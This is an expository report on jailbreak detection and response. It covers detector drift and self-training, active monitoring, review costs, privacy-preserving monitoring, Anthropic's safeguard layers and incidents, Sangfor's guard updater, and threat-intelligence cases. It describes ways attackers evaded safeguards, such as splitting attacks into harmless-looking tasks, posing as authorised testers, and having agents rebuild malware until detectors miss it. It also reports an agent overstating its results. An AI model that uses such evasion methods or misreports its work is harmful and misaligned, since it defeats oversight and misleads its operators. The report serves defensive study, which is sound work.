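Attackers also change their methods, so a detector that worked last year may miss this year's jailbreaks. To measure how quickly this happens, Piet and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, assembled 19,650 harmless prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks from public sources, all dated between February and December 2023. A provider's own traffic would have been the best test, but privacy restrictions prevented them from using it.

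The harmless prompts are real queries from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Peng and colleagues also used. The researchers checked 1,200 suspicious entries by hand and found 54 jailbreaks. About 900 of the other jailbreaks came from forum posts.

The remaining 3,000 are simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website that listed reusable jailbreaks that visitors could vote on. From 188 Internet Archive snapshots of the site, the researchers got 76 jailbreaks and a record of each one's popularity. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, assuming two equally common kinds of user. A novice picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to v, its net votes that day. An experienced user follows trends and picks one with probability proportional to dv/dt, the rate at which its votes are rising. The researchers then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak.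 Their description of the collection as real user interactions fits the harmless prompts much better than the jailbreaks.

Their detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained to decide whether a prompt contained a jailbreak. They trained it on the first month's data, with labels that people had checked, and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

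### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label each week's traffic to keep a detector current would be far too expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labels every new prompt as harmless or a jailbreak. The system adds the labeled prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, then trains a new detector for the following week. People label only the first month's data.

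The researchers compared the methods at fixed false-positive rates. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each method missed over the whole period.

| Detector | Missed when 1% of harmless prompts are flagged | Missed when 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, an existing Meta detector | 13.1% | not reported |
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
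| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Training the detector on its own labels worked as well as training it on human labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to universal jailbreaks changing slowly. A new jailbreak was usually similar enough to older ones that the detector labelled it correctly, though with less confidence, and the next version of the detector could then be trained on it.

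Self-training did much worse when the first detector was poor, because its mistakes became training data. With one week of initial labels instead of a month, and 1% of harmless prompts flagged, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while a detector that was never retrained caught 98.0%. At a stricter setting, with 0.3% flagged, weekly self-training helped (97.3% against 95.5%), but retraining every two months brought no gain. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save computing costs, also did slightly worse than never retraining. With human labels, the detector caught at least 99.6% of jailbreaks however often the researchers retrained it, so a company has good reason to pay for careful labels at the start and to keep checking some afterwards.

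I would not expect a commercial service to reach a 0.3% miss rate this way.

The simulated users draw repeatedly on the same 76 jailbreaks, so each one will usually appear again after the detector first encounters it, whereas real attackers alter a prompt once it stops working. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and they left out jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, such as Crescendo, or that work for only one request. A completely new kind of jailbreak is the worst case for self-training, because if the detector labels it harmless, that label trains the next detector to allow it.

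### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, to detect new kinds of jailbreak. It tests what a prompt does and largely ignores how it looks.

1. An OpenAI moderation tool checks the model's answer. If the answer looks harmless, the process stops there, which keeps the cost down.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separates the suspected trick from the harmful request inside it. It did this correctly in 95% of tests.
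3. The system inserts ten known harmful requests into the trick, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to the open-weight model Mistral-7B.
4. The moderation tool classifies the ten answers. If they cover at least five types of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm separates universal jailbreaks, which produce a different type for each request, from prompts written for one purpose. A long prompt designed to extract a violent story tends to produce the same story whichever request the system inserts, so all ten answers show one type of harm.

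Active monitoring needs no training or human labels, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. While flagging 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but many of those had failed. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks.

The ranking reversed on unfamiliar jailbreaks, where active monitoring did better than the self-trained detector. The test used GCG and AutoDAN, two automated techniques that generate jailbreak text unlike anything in the dataset. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

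Active monitoring also raises some odd false alarms. It flagged a request to shorten a social media profile that began "Professional beach bum, amateur shark wrestler" because the moderation tool had wrongly marked the answer as harmful. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to point analysts to possible new threats, since it raises too many false alarms for automatic retraining.

Active monitoring is weakest at its first step, because it stops checking any answer that looks harmless. Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier guards with such answers, including some that renamed chemicals as food flavourings, and active monitoring would probably have missed them too. It could also miss a jailbreak that works on the company's own model but not on Mistral-7B.

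### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a problem on a large service. Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its first detector catches 90% of the malicious conversations (90% recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A slower second detector checks only the flagged conversations, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

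| Stage | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

After the first stage, fewer than one flag in 100 is real. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 210 people working eight-hour days. After the second stage, it needs four. But the two detectors together miss 19 of the 100 malicious conversations, and nobody reviews those.

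The second stage would probably do worse in practice, because the second detector is more likely than usual to flag a harmless conversation that the first one wrongly flagged, such as a toxicologist's question about nerve agents. If it wrongly kept 10% of these conversations instead of 1%, reviewers would see about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. False alarms would also make up a larger share of what reviewers see if misuse were rarer. With ten malicious conversations a day instead of 100, and the original 1% rate, the two stages would pass on about eight real cases and 100 false ones.

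This problem is easy to miss in research datasets because attacks make up so much of the data. About one prompt in six in JailbreaksOverTime is a jailbreak, compared with one in 100,000 in the example. The dataset also has only 19,650 harmless prompts, so a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 20 of them. That makes the dataset too small to show whether a detector could reach the much lower rates that a large service might want.

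Looking at accounts as well as single conversations can help a great deal in telling attackers from harmless users. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a harmless account with 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.02% chance of two or more. An attacker with three malicious conversations would get at least two flags 97% of the time. These figures optimistically assume that errors are independent, but a nurse who asks about overdoses today may well ask again tomorrow. This method also requires the company to keep conversations long enough to connect them.

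### Finding patterns without reading private conversations

Companies try to find patterns of misuse without having staff read private chats. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, is an early example. A language model summarises conversations while leaving out personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts read descriptions of the groups. This can reveal many accounts doing the same unusual thing, but a jailbreak that one person uses a few times is unlikely to form a group.

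Current practice relies on automated review, with people looking at only a few conversations. Under the rules Anthropic introduced for its most capable models in June 2026, its staff cannot read prompts and answers by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. An attacker who spreads requests over several months would therefore leave only part of the pattern in the stored data at any time.

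The rules mainly affected business customers with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts or answers after processing them. Real-time guards still check this traffic, but monitors that run later have nothing to analyse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

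Many customers in regulated industries found it hard to use models whose providers retained their data. Both companies responded by letting automated systems search for patterns while the customer controls the data. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law and keeps for manual review.

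Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen login details, and send what they flag to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, so the customer must review them, including the false alarms. At the first detector's rate in the example above, a bank with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would have about 100 false alarms to check.

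According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the scheme will reach customers in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it is ready. For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the ability to look across conversations, which it says effective detection requires. Anthropic still runs real-time classifiers on their traffic and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it, according to its *Covered Models*.

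These schemes also make it harder to learn from a jailbreak after detecting it. Retraining a guard requires the prompt itself, but unless the customer shares the conversation, the provider may have only an alert, or nothing. A bank whose login details were stolen has good reason to share it. If the customer is the attacker and doesn't share it, OpenAI could still close the account based on its alert, but it would have no example from which to train the guard.

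## What happens between spotting a jailbreak and closing it?

Training a patched classifier can take less than an hour. Most of the delay comes before and after training, while staff work out whether the jailbreak is real and serious, check that the patch doesn't block too many ordinary users, and release it. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat.

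### Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sorts protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because its tests could not rule out that the model needed those protections.

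Anthropic had outlined the design in October 2024, with four layers:

1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to whom. Most customers get the standard set, and organisations that pass a manual check can work with some classifiers switched off. Anthropic can switch them back on if it sees misuse.
2. Real-time classifiers check prompts and answers. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the tier covers the other three kinds too.
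3. Asynchronous monitoring examines answers afterwards. In the 2024 plan, a small, cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. Jailbreak detection with rapid response takes what the monitors and the bug bounty turn up and uses it to update the classifiers in the second layer.

How fast the fourth layer must work depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur weapon-maker would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a few days would help much less than a permanent one. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

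Whether that holds depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how fast Anthropic closes them. For it to hold, new ones can appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days if each stays open for ten days, or once every five to ten days if each stays open for one. The forecast rests on judgement and covers only public jailbreaks. For private ones, Anthropic relies on bounty hunters and other testers to find the same trick before an attacker has used it much.

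### Confirming a jailbreak and ranking it

Staff first have to check that a reported jailbreak works and that the answers it produces are harmful enough to matter. One way to judge the harm is to see whether weaker models can do the same task. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution.

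Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically rated level 0.

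This makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw back then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Staff can raise a level above the calculated score but cannot lower it. They can raise it when no quick fix exists, for example, which is sensible because the four scores don't measure how long the jailbreak will stay open.

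Staff also have to reproduce the jailbreak on other questions, since one successful conversation doesn't show that it is universal. This can take skill and patience. In a public challenge against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. After answering seven, those four still needed at least three more hours for the last one. A safety team working from a copied transcript may struggle in the same way and underestimate the jailbreak.

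A weak jailbreak can also be refined into a strong one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system that government testers built to refine attacks step by step. (CAISI is the US counterpart of Britain's AISI.) The system turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve its safeguards. A team that sets minor reports aside should therefore keep them and test whether the jailbreaks can be made stronger.

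### Choosing between a stopgap, a patch and a redesign

Anthropic chooses its response based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the response would cost, and how much the response would inconvenience legitimate users. According to the 2025 report, adjusting the existing classifiers can often take one to ten days, while an attack that exposes a basic weakness may need a new defence, which takes weeks to months. Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers to read answers together with questions was one of these slower fixes.

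Under the 2024 plan, if staff cannot patch a jailbreak at once, they change the model's instructions in the meantime to reinforce its safety rules. This is quick because it needs no training, but it acts only on the model that the jailbreak already works against. Another option is to make the classifiers stricter across the board, but this blocks more requests from ordinary users. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

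The usual patch is to retrain on machine-written variants of the jailbreak. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking its earlier guard. It split them by date and trained a classifier on variants of the first half. The share of attacks from the second half that got through fell from 11% to 0.53%. The test is more realistic than the 2024 benchmark in one respect, because people wrote the later attacks. But they were attacking the old guard, not the patched one, so the experiment doesn't show how long a patch lasts once attackers notice it.

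Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Releasing it could add days in some cases.

### Testing, releasing and looking back

The same experiment showed why a company should not rush the evaluation. The patched classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably reverse the increase. Without that step, each patch could block a few more biologists, and several patches a year could make the classifier much stricter without anyone intending it.

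A patch can also reopen an old vulnerability, so a company needs to test each patch against a library of past attacks. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on attacks that had worked against an early version. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Anthropic also made 10,000 test prompts by disguising 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak tricks, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Its bug bounty and other testing before launch found several more jailbreaks, most of which produced poor or incomplete answers. Anthropic described effective fixes as "available" for all of them, which is a weaker claim than saying it had released each fix within a stated time.

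Releasing a fix carries the risk that the output classifiers go down while the model keeps answering. Nobody needs a jailbreak during such a period, and Anthropic treats it as worse than one in which a universal jailbreak is public. A cautious provider would have the model return an error whenever the classifiers are down.

Once the fix is live, staff watch for the attack to return in a new form. They should also check what got through before the fix, which can be hard. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that its biological classifiers had not been running on its contractors' platforms, and that the setting responsible had also switched off logging. According to The Next Web, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search the raw transcripts of about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate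 testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

How reassuring the result is depends on how well Sonnet 5 detects dangerous conversations, because people read fewer than 100 transcripts. A provider that kept no transcripts could not have run this check.

Much of the time a system is exposed can pass before anyone responds. In another incident from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, also reported by The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers. The 90 minutes doesn't indicate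 how long a jailbreak takes to fix, because this was stolen access, and cutting off a key is much faster than training a classifier to recognise a new jailbreak.

### Sangfor's guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has automated most of these steps. It sells a guard that screens prompts and answers in its customers' AI systems, and since April 2026 it has updated that guard mainly through a system called SESG. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG in unusual detail, though the results are self-reported and some of the researchers work at Sangfor.

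Two things can trigger an update. One is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security staff may learn about from customers, their own test attacks, research papers or forums. They write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples. The other is a harmful topic that the guard has never learned, such as gambling advice. Requests on such a topic use ordinary wording that doesn't look like an attack, and customers are usually the ones who notice them.

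SESG also searches for new topics itself. It turns each conversation x into an embedding φ(x) and measures how far it lies from the ten most similar training examples x′:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The system scores each conversation by how much it differs from the training data, with similar conversations scoring near zero. It keeps a conversation if its score is higher than 99% of the scores training examples get when compared with one another, then groups the kept conversations by similarity. Once a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. A jailbreak that one careful person uses five times would not reach staff review.

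After staff confirm a trigger, three agents (programs built around language models) take over.

The generation agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, it rewrites both kinds of request in the new style, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the style itself. For a new topic such as gambling, the harmless examples stay on the same subject, for instance advice on how to stop gambling.

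The validation agent checks the labels and then has the current guard classify each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guard ever gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones, with more from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guard handles better. This matters because a guard tends to make mostly one kind of error, either missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. Sangfor's original guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, but with role-play prompts it wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless ones. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy examples, the updated guard scored eight or nine points lower on both threats.

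The routing agent trains the new guard and uses its F1 score to decide what to do next. F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), here on a scale of 0 to 100, where precision P is the share of flagged items that are harmful and recall R is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. If the guard scores below 90 on the new threat, the agent orders new training data. If it scores 95 or more, and its score on no earlier threat has dropped by more than five points, the agent releases it. Otherwise, the agent adds a stage of reinforcement learning that concentrates on the remaining mistakes. After two failures, staff take over.

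Sangfor retrains from the same base model each round, using all the data kept so far. This preserves the model's earlier skills and lets Sangfor discard a bad update completely. A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, including about two hours of human work. Doing the job by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

The table shows F1 scores for six threats, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

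| Threat | Original guard | After the round that targeted it | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

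After all six rounds, the guard's score on each threat was less than a point below its score from that threat's own round, if it had fallen at all, although its score on classical Chinese had temporarily dropped by 1.4 points. The final guard also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that resemble the jailbreaks in the table but were not in its training data. It scored higher than the original guard on five of six general safety benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth, where its score had fallen by four points in the fourth round before recovering. Sangfor's release rule covers only earlier threats, so a drop in general ability would not by itself stop an update.

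Over two months, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models that write the examples handle such languages poorly. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not address jailbreaks like Crescendo, which build up over a conversation.

Some of the guard's success is in enforcing official positions. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the places where it operates and include "subversion of state power", and the guard scored nearly perfectly on territorial claims. The technique would work equally well for any other rule. The 16 hours start when staff begin confirming the threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed. They also exclude any wait for release approval, which Ming and colleagues say now partly determines the speed of the response.

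The system's developers chose to require human confirmation for updates instead of letting the system trigger them itself. Attackers can corrupt the data a safeguard adapts on, as the experiments in *Rapid Poison* showed, and human confirmation makes that harder.

### Withdrawing the model

A provider can also close a jailbreak by taking the whole model offline. Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, indirectly because of its misuse safeguards. Anthropic suspended it because of an export-control order that followed the Amazon researchers' bypass of those safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as an escalation in the US use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from advanced AI models.

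During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. When a request is flagged, Fable 5 shows the user a notice and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a user whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extremely strong.

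Anthropic says weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked. If that is right, its own draft scale would rate the bypass at zero, yet the bypass led to the most drastic response available. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, but the government had no agreed scale to check it against, and the company had no way to limit the shutdown to the people the order covered. Withdrawing the models also cut off defenders who were using them to find and fix flaws. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, because Anthropic could restrict it to customers the government had approved.

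The 19 days include the investigation, work on the new classifier and the government's decision to lift the order, so they are a poor estimate of how long the repair itself took.

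## What do threat-intelligence teams at AI companies find and do?

Threat-intelligence teams look for the people behind misuse, work out what those people want and cut off their access. Most of the hackers they find use AI to prepare familiar kinds of attack more quickly. Since 2025 the teams have also found a growing number who hand much of the attack itself to AI agents, which take one action after another without waiting for a person.

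Many people who misuse hosted models don't need a universal jailbreak, because an intruder can ask a model to scan a network or repair a login script in the same words a security tester would use. Investigators therefore look at everything an account does and at related activity outside it.

### How an investigation runs

An investigation begins with a lead, which only has to be good enough to justify a closer look. Automated detectors supply many leads, and outsiders supply others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says that a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led the company to a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large group of accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers, who take remote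 jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. Anthropic found these accounts through public reporting, then more through private exchanges with partners.

Investigators next work out which accounts and websites belong together. They look for details that unconnected people are unlikely to share, such as the same servers or the same long instructions. One network ran about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. The domains had all been registered from France within ten weeks of each other, and the sites ran on the same hosting setup, which let Anthropic connect them to a single Claude account.

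The team also has to establish that the harm is real, because security professionals are paid to attack computer systems with the owners' permission. In 2025 a criminal whom Anthropic labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for a data-extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the criminal claimed to be an authorised tester working under support contracts. But the criminal also had Claude study victims' finances and write ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000, which no authorised tester would need.

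Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what happens to the material they produce once it leaves the platform, so it checks its findings about influence campaigns against public reporting and data from other platforms. A social network usually sees a campaign only when the posts appear. Because people also use Claude to plan campaigns, Anthropic can sometimes stop one before it has an audience.

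Attribution means deciding who is responsible. Anthropic gives each group a label beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and can track it before knowing who its members are. To identify them, investigators consider language, aliases, choice of targets, working methods and similarities to groups that other security companies have described. Any of these can mislead (anyone can write a comment in Russian, for example), so investigators state how confident they are and often make only a partial attribution. Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It saw signs that customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo might be paying for the work, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing it.

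A company needs less proof to cut a group off than to name it, because it can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who is behind it. The team may also warn victims or help fix a flaw that the attackers planned to use. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026), Google disclosed in May 2026 that criminals had code to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, using a flaw the tool's maker did not know about. Google worked with the maker to fix it.

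Google had no account to close in that case because it found no sign that the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. It judged with high confidence that some AI model had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, many tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Those features are reasonable evidence of how somebody wrote the code, but not of who wrote it.

The team then shares what it learns with the engineers who build the safeguards and with outsiders who can use it. Investigators often share indicators, such as web domains and IP addresses, that another company can look for in its own records. After closing the accounts behind a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published the operators' domains and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had appeared in their stores. Indicators are easy to check, but they stop being useful when the operators change them.

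### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Its investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. The operators had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

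Together, the tasks formed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group broke into a few of its targets.

AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, and human operators stepped in at four to six decision points in each hacking attempt, according to *Google*, a trade news story from MSSP Alert. The group had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools, so the agent could run a tool, read the result and decide what to try next. Earlier attackers had mostly asked a chatbot for advice and typed the commands themselves.

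The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that it also added classifiers for this kind of activity and began developing tools to catch it earlier. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November, about two months after the first sign. The investigation took ten days, but the group had been using Claude for some time before it began.

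### GTG-20006 and its self-repairing malware

Spies who break into computers often build their own malware and use it until security companies learn to recognise it. They then have to rebuild it, which takes time and skilled people, so even late detection hinders them.

GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic reported in September 2026, used AI to avoid much of that cost. Its agents monitored whether security products had started to detect its malware. When one did, the agents modified and retested the malware until nothing detected it, then prepared the new version for use. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them.

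The targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

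Agents did much of the phishing and organised the stolen data, while the operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. People still chose the targets, and Anthropic places this case below the most autonomous ones in its report.

Anthropic's attribution is more cautious in this case than in the 2025 campaign. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic calls its findings "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which used hotel guest WiFi to reach particular travellers. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the group's activity more than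 its attribution.

Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case it reported, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. But it does not say what first drew its attention to GTG-20006, when it acted or how many accounts it closed, so outsiders cannot follow the case from beginning to end.

Closing the accounts probably hurt this group more than another malware signature would have. The agents would have responded to a signature by rebuilding the malware again, and the ban cut off the model they used for this. The group could still switch to another company's model or return under new names.

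### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Companies choose cases like these because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only banned accounts whose records were detailed enough to classify, so the sample probably leans towards people who used Claude heavily.

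Anthropic's researchers summarised each account's activity and extracted the attack techniques from the summary. They matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

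| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

So most accounts used Claude to prepare tools, and few used it to move through a victim's network. This differs from the espionage cases, even though 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code and so had an agent available.

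Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds up three things: the threat that the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Security teams traditionally multiply:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying the factors makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, even though a company would want to find that person early. Adding the factors avoids this, but the sum does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

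The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so the change came from which techniques people used. The use of Claude to find valid user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If Anthropic became better at spotting activity inside networks, the sample would contain more of it even if attackers had not changed. The selection rule could have a similar effect if investigators kept fuller records on dangerous accounts later in the year. The increase is therefore evidence of riskier use, but it does not measure how much riskier attackers as a whole have become.

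The study also tested signs that investigators have traditionally used to recognise a dangerous attacker, and most worked poorly. Technical skill and the number of techniques used correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply knowledge an attacker lacks, so a long list of techniques no longer indicates an expert.

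Lateral movement was a better sign of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 on the risk score, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap comes from how the score is calculated, because it includes how much the model contributed.

GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues say it was dangerous because its agent linked ordinary techniques into one operation and chose the next step itself. ATT&CK had no entry for that behaviour, and Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how to add one.

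### What OpenAI and Google have reported

In October 2025, OpenAI's investigators wrote that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and were not gaining new attack abilities from OpenAI's models. The investigators had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Russian-speaking, Korean-speaking and Chinese-speaking groups had used ChatGPT for tasks such as fixing code and writing phishing messages. When the models refused openly malicious requests, one group asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that it could assemble itself.

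OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a case in which AI was only one tool among several. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked for help editing a progress report, which suggested to the investigators that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

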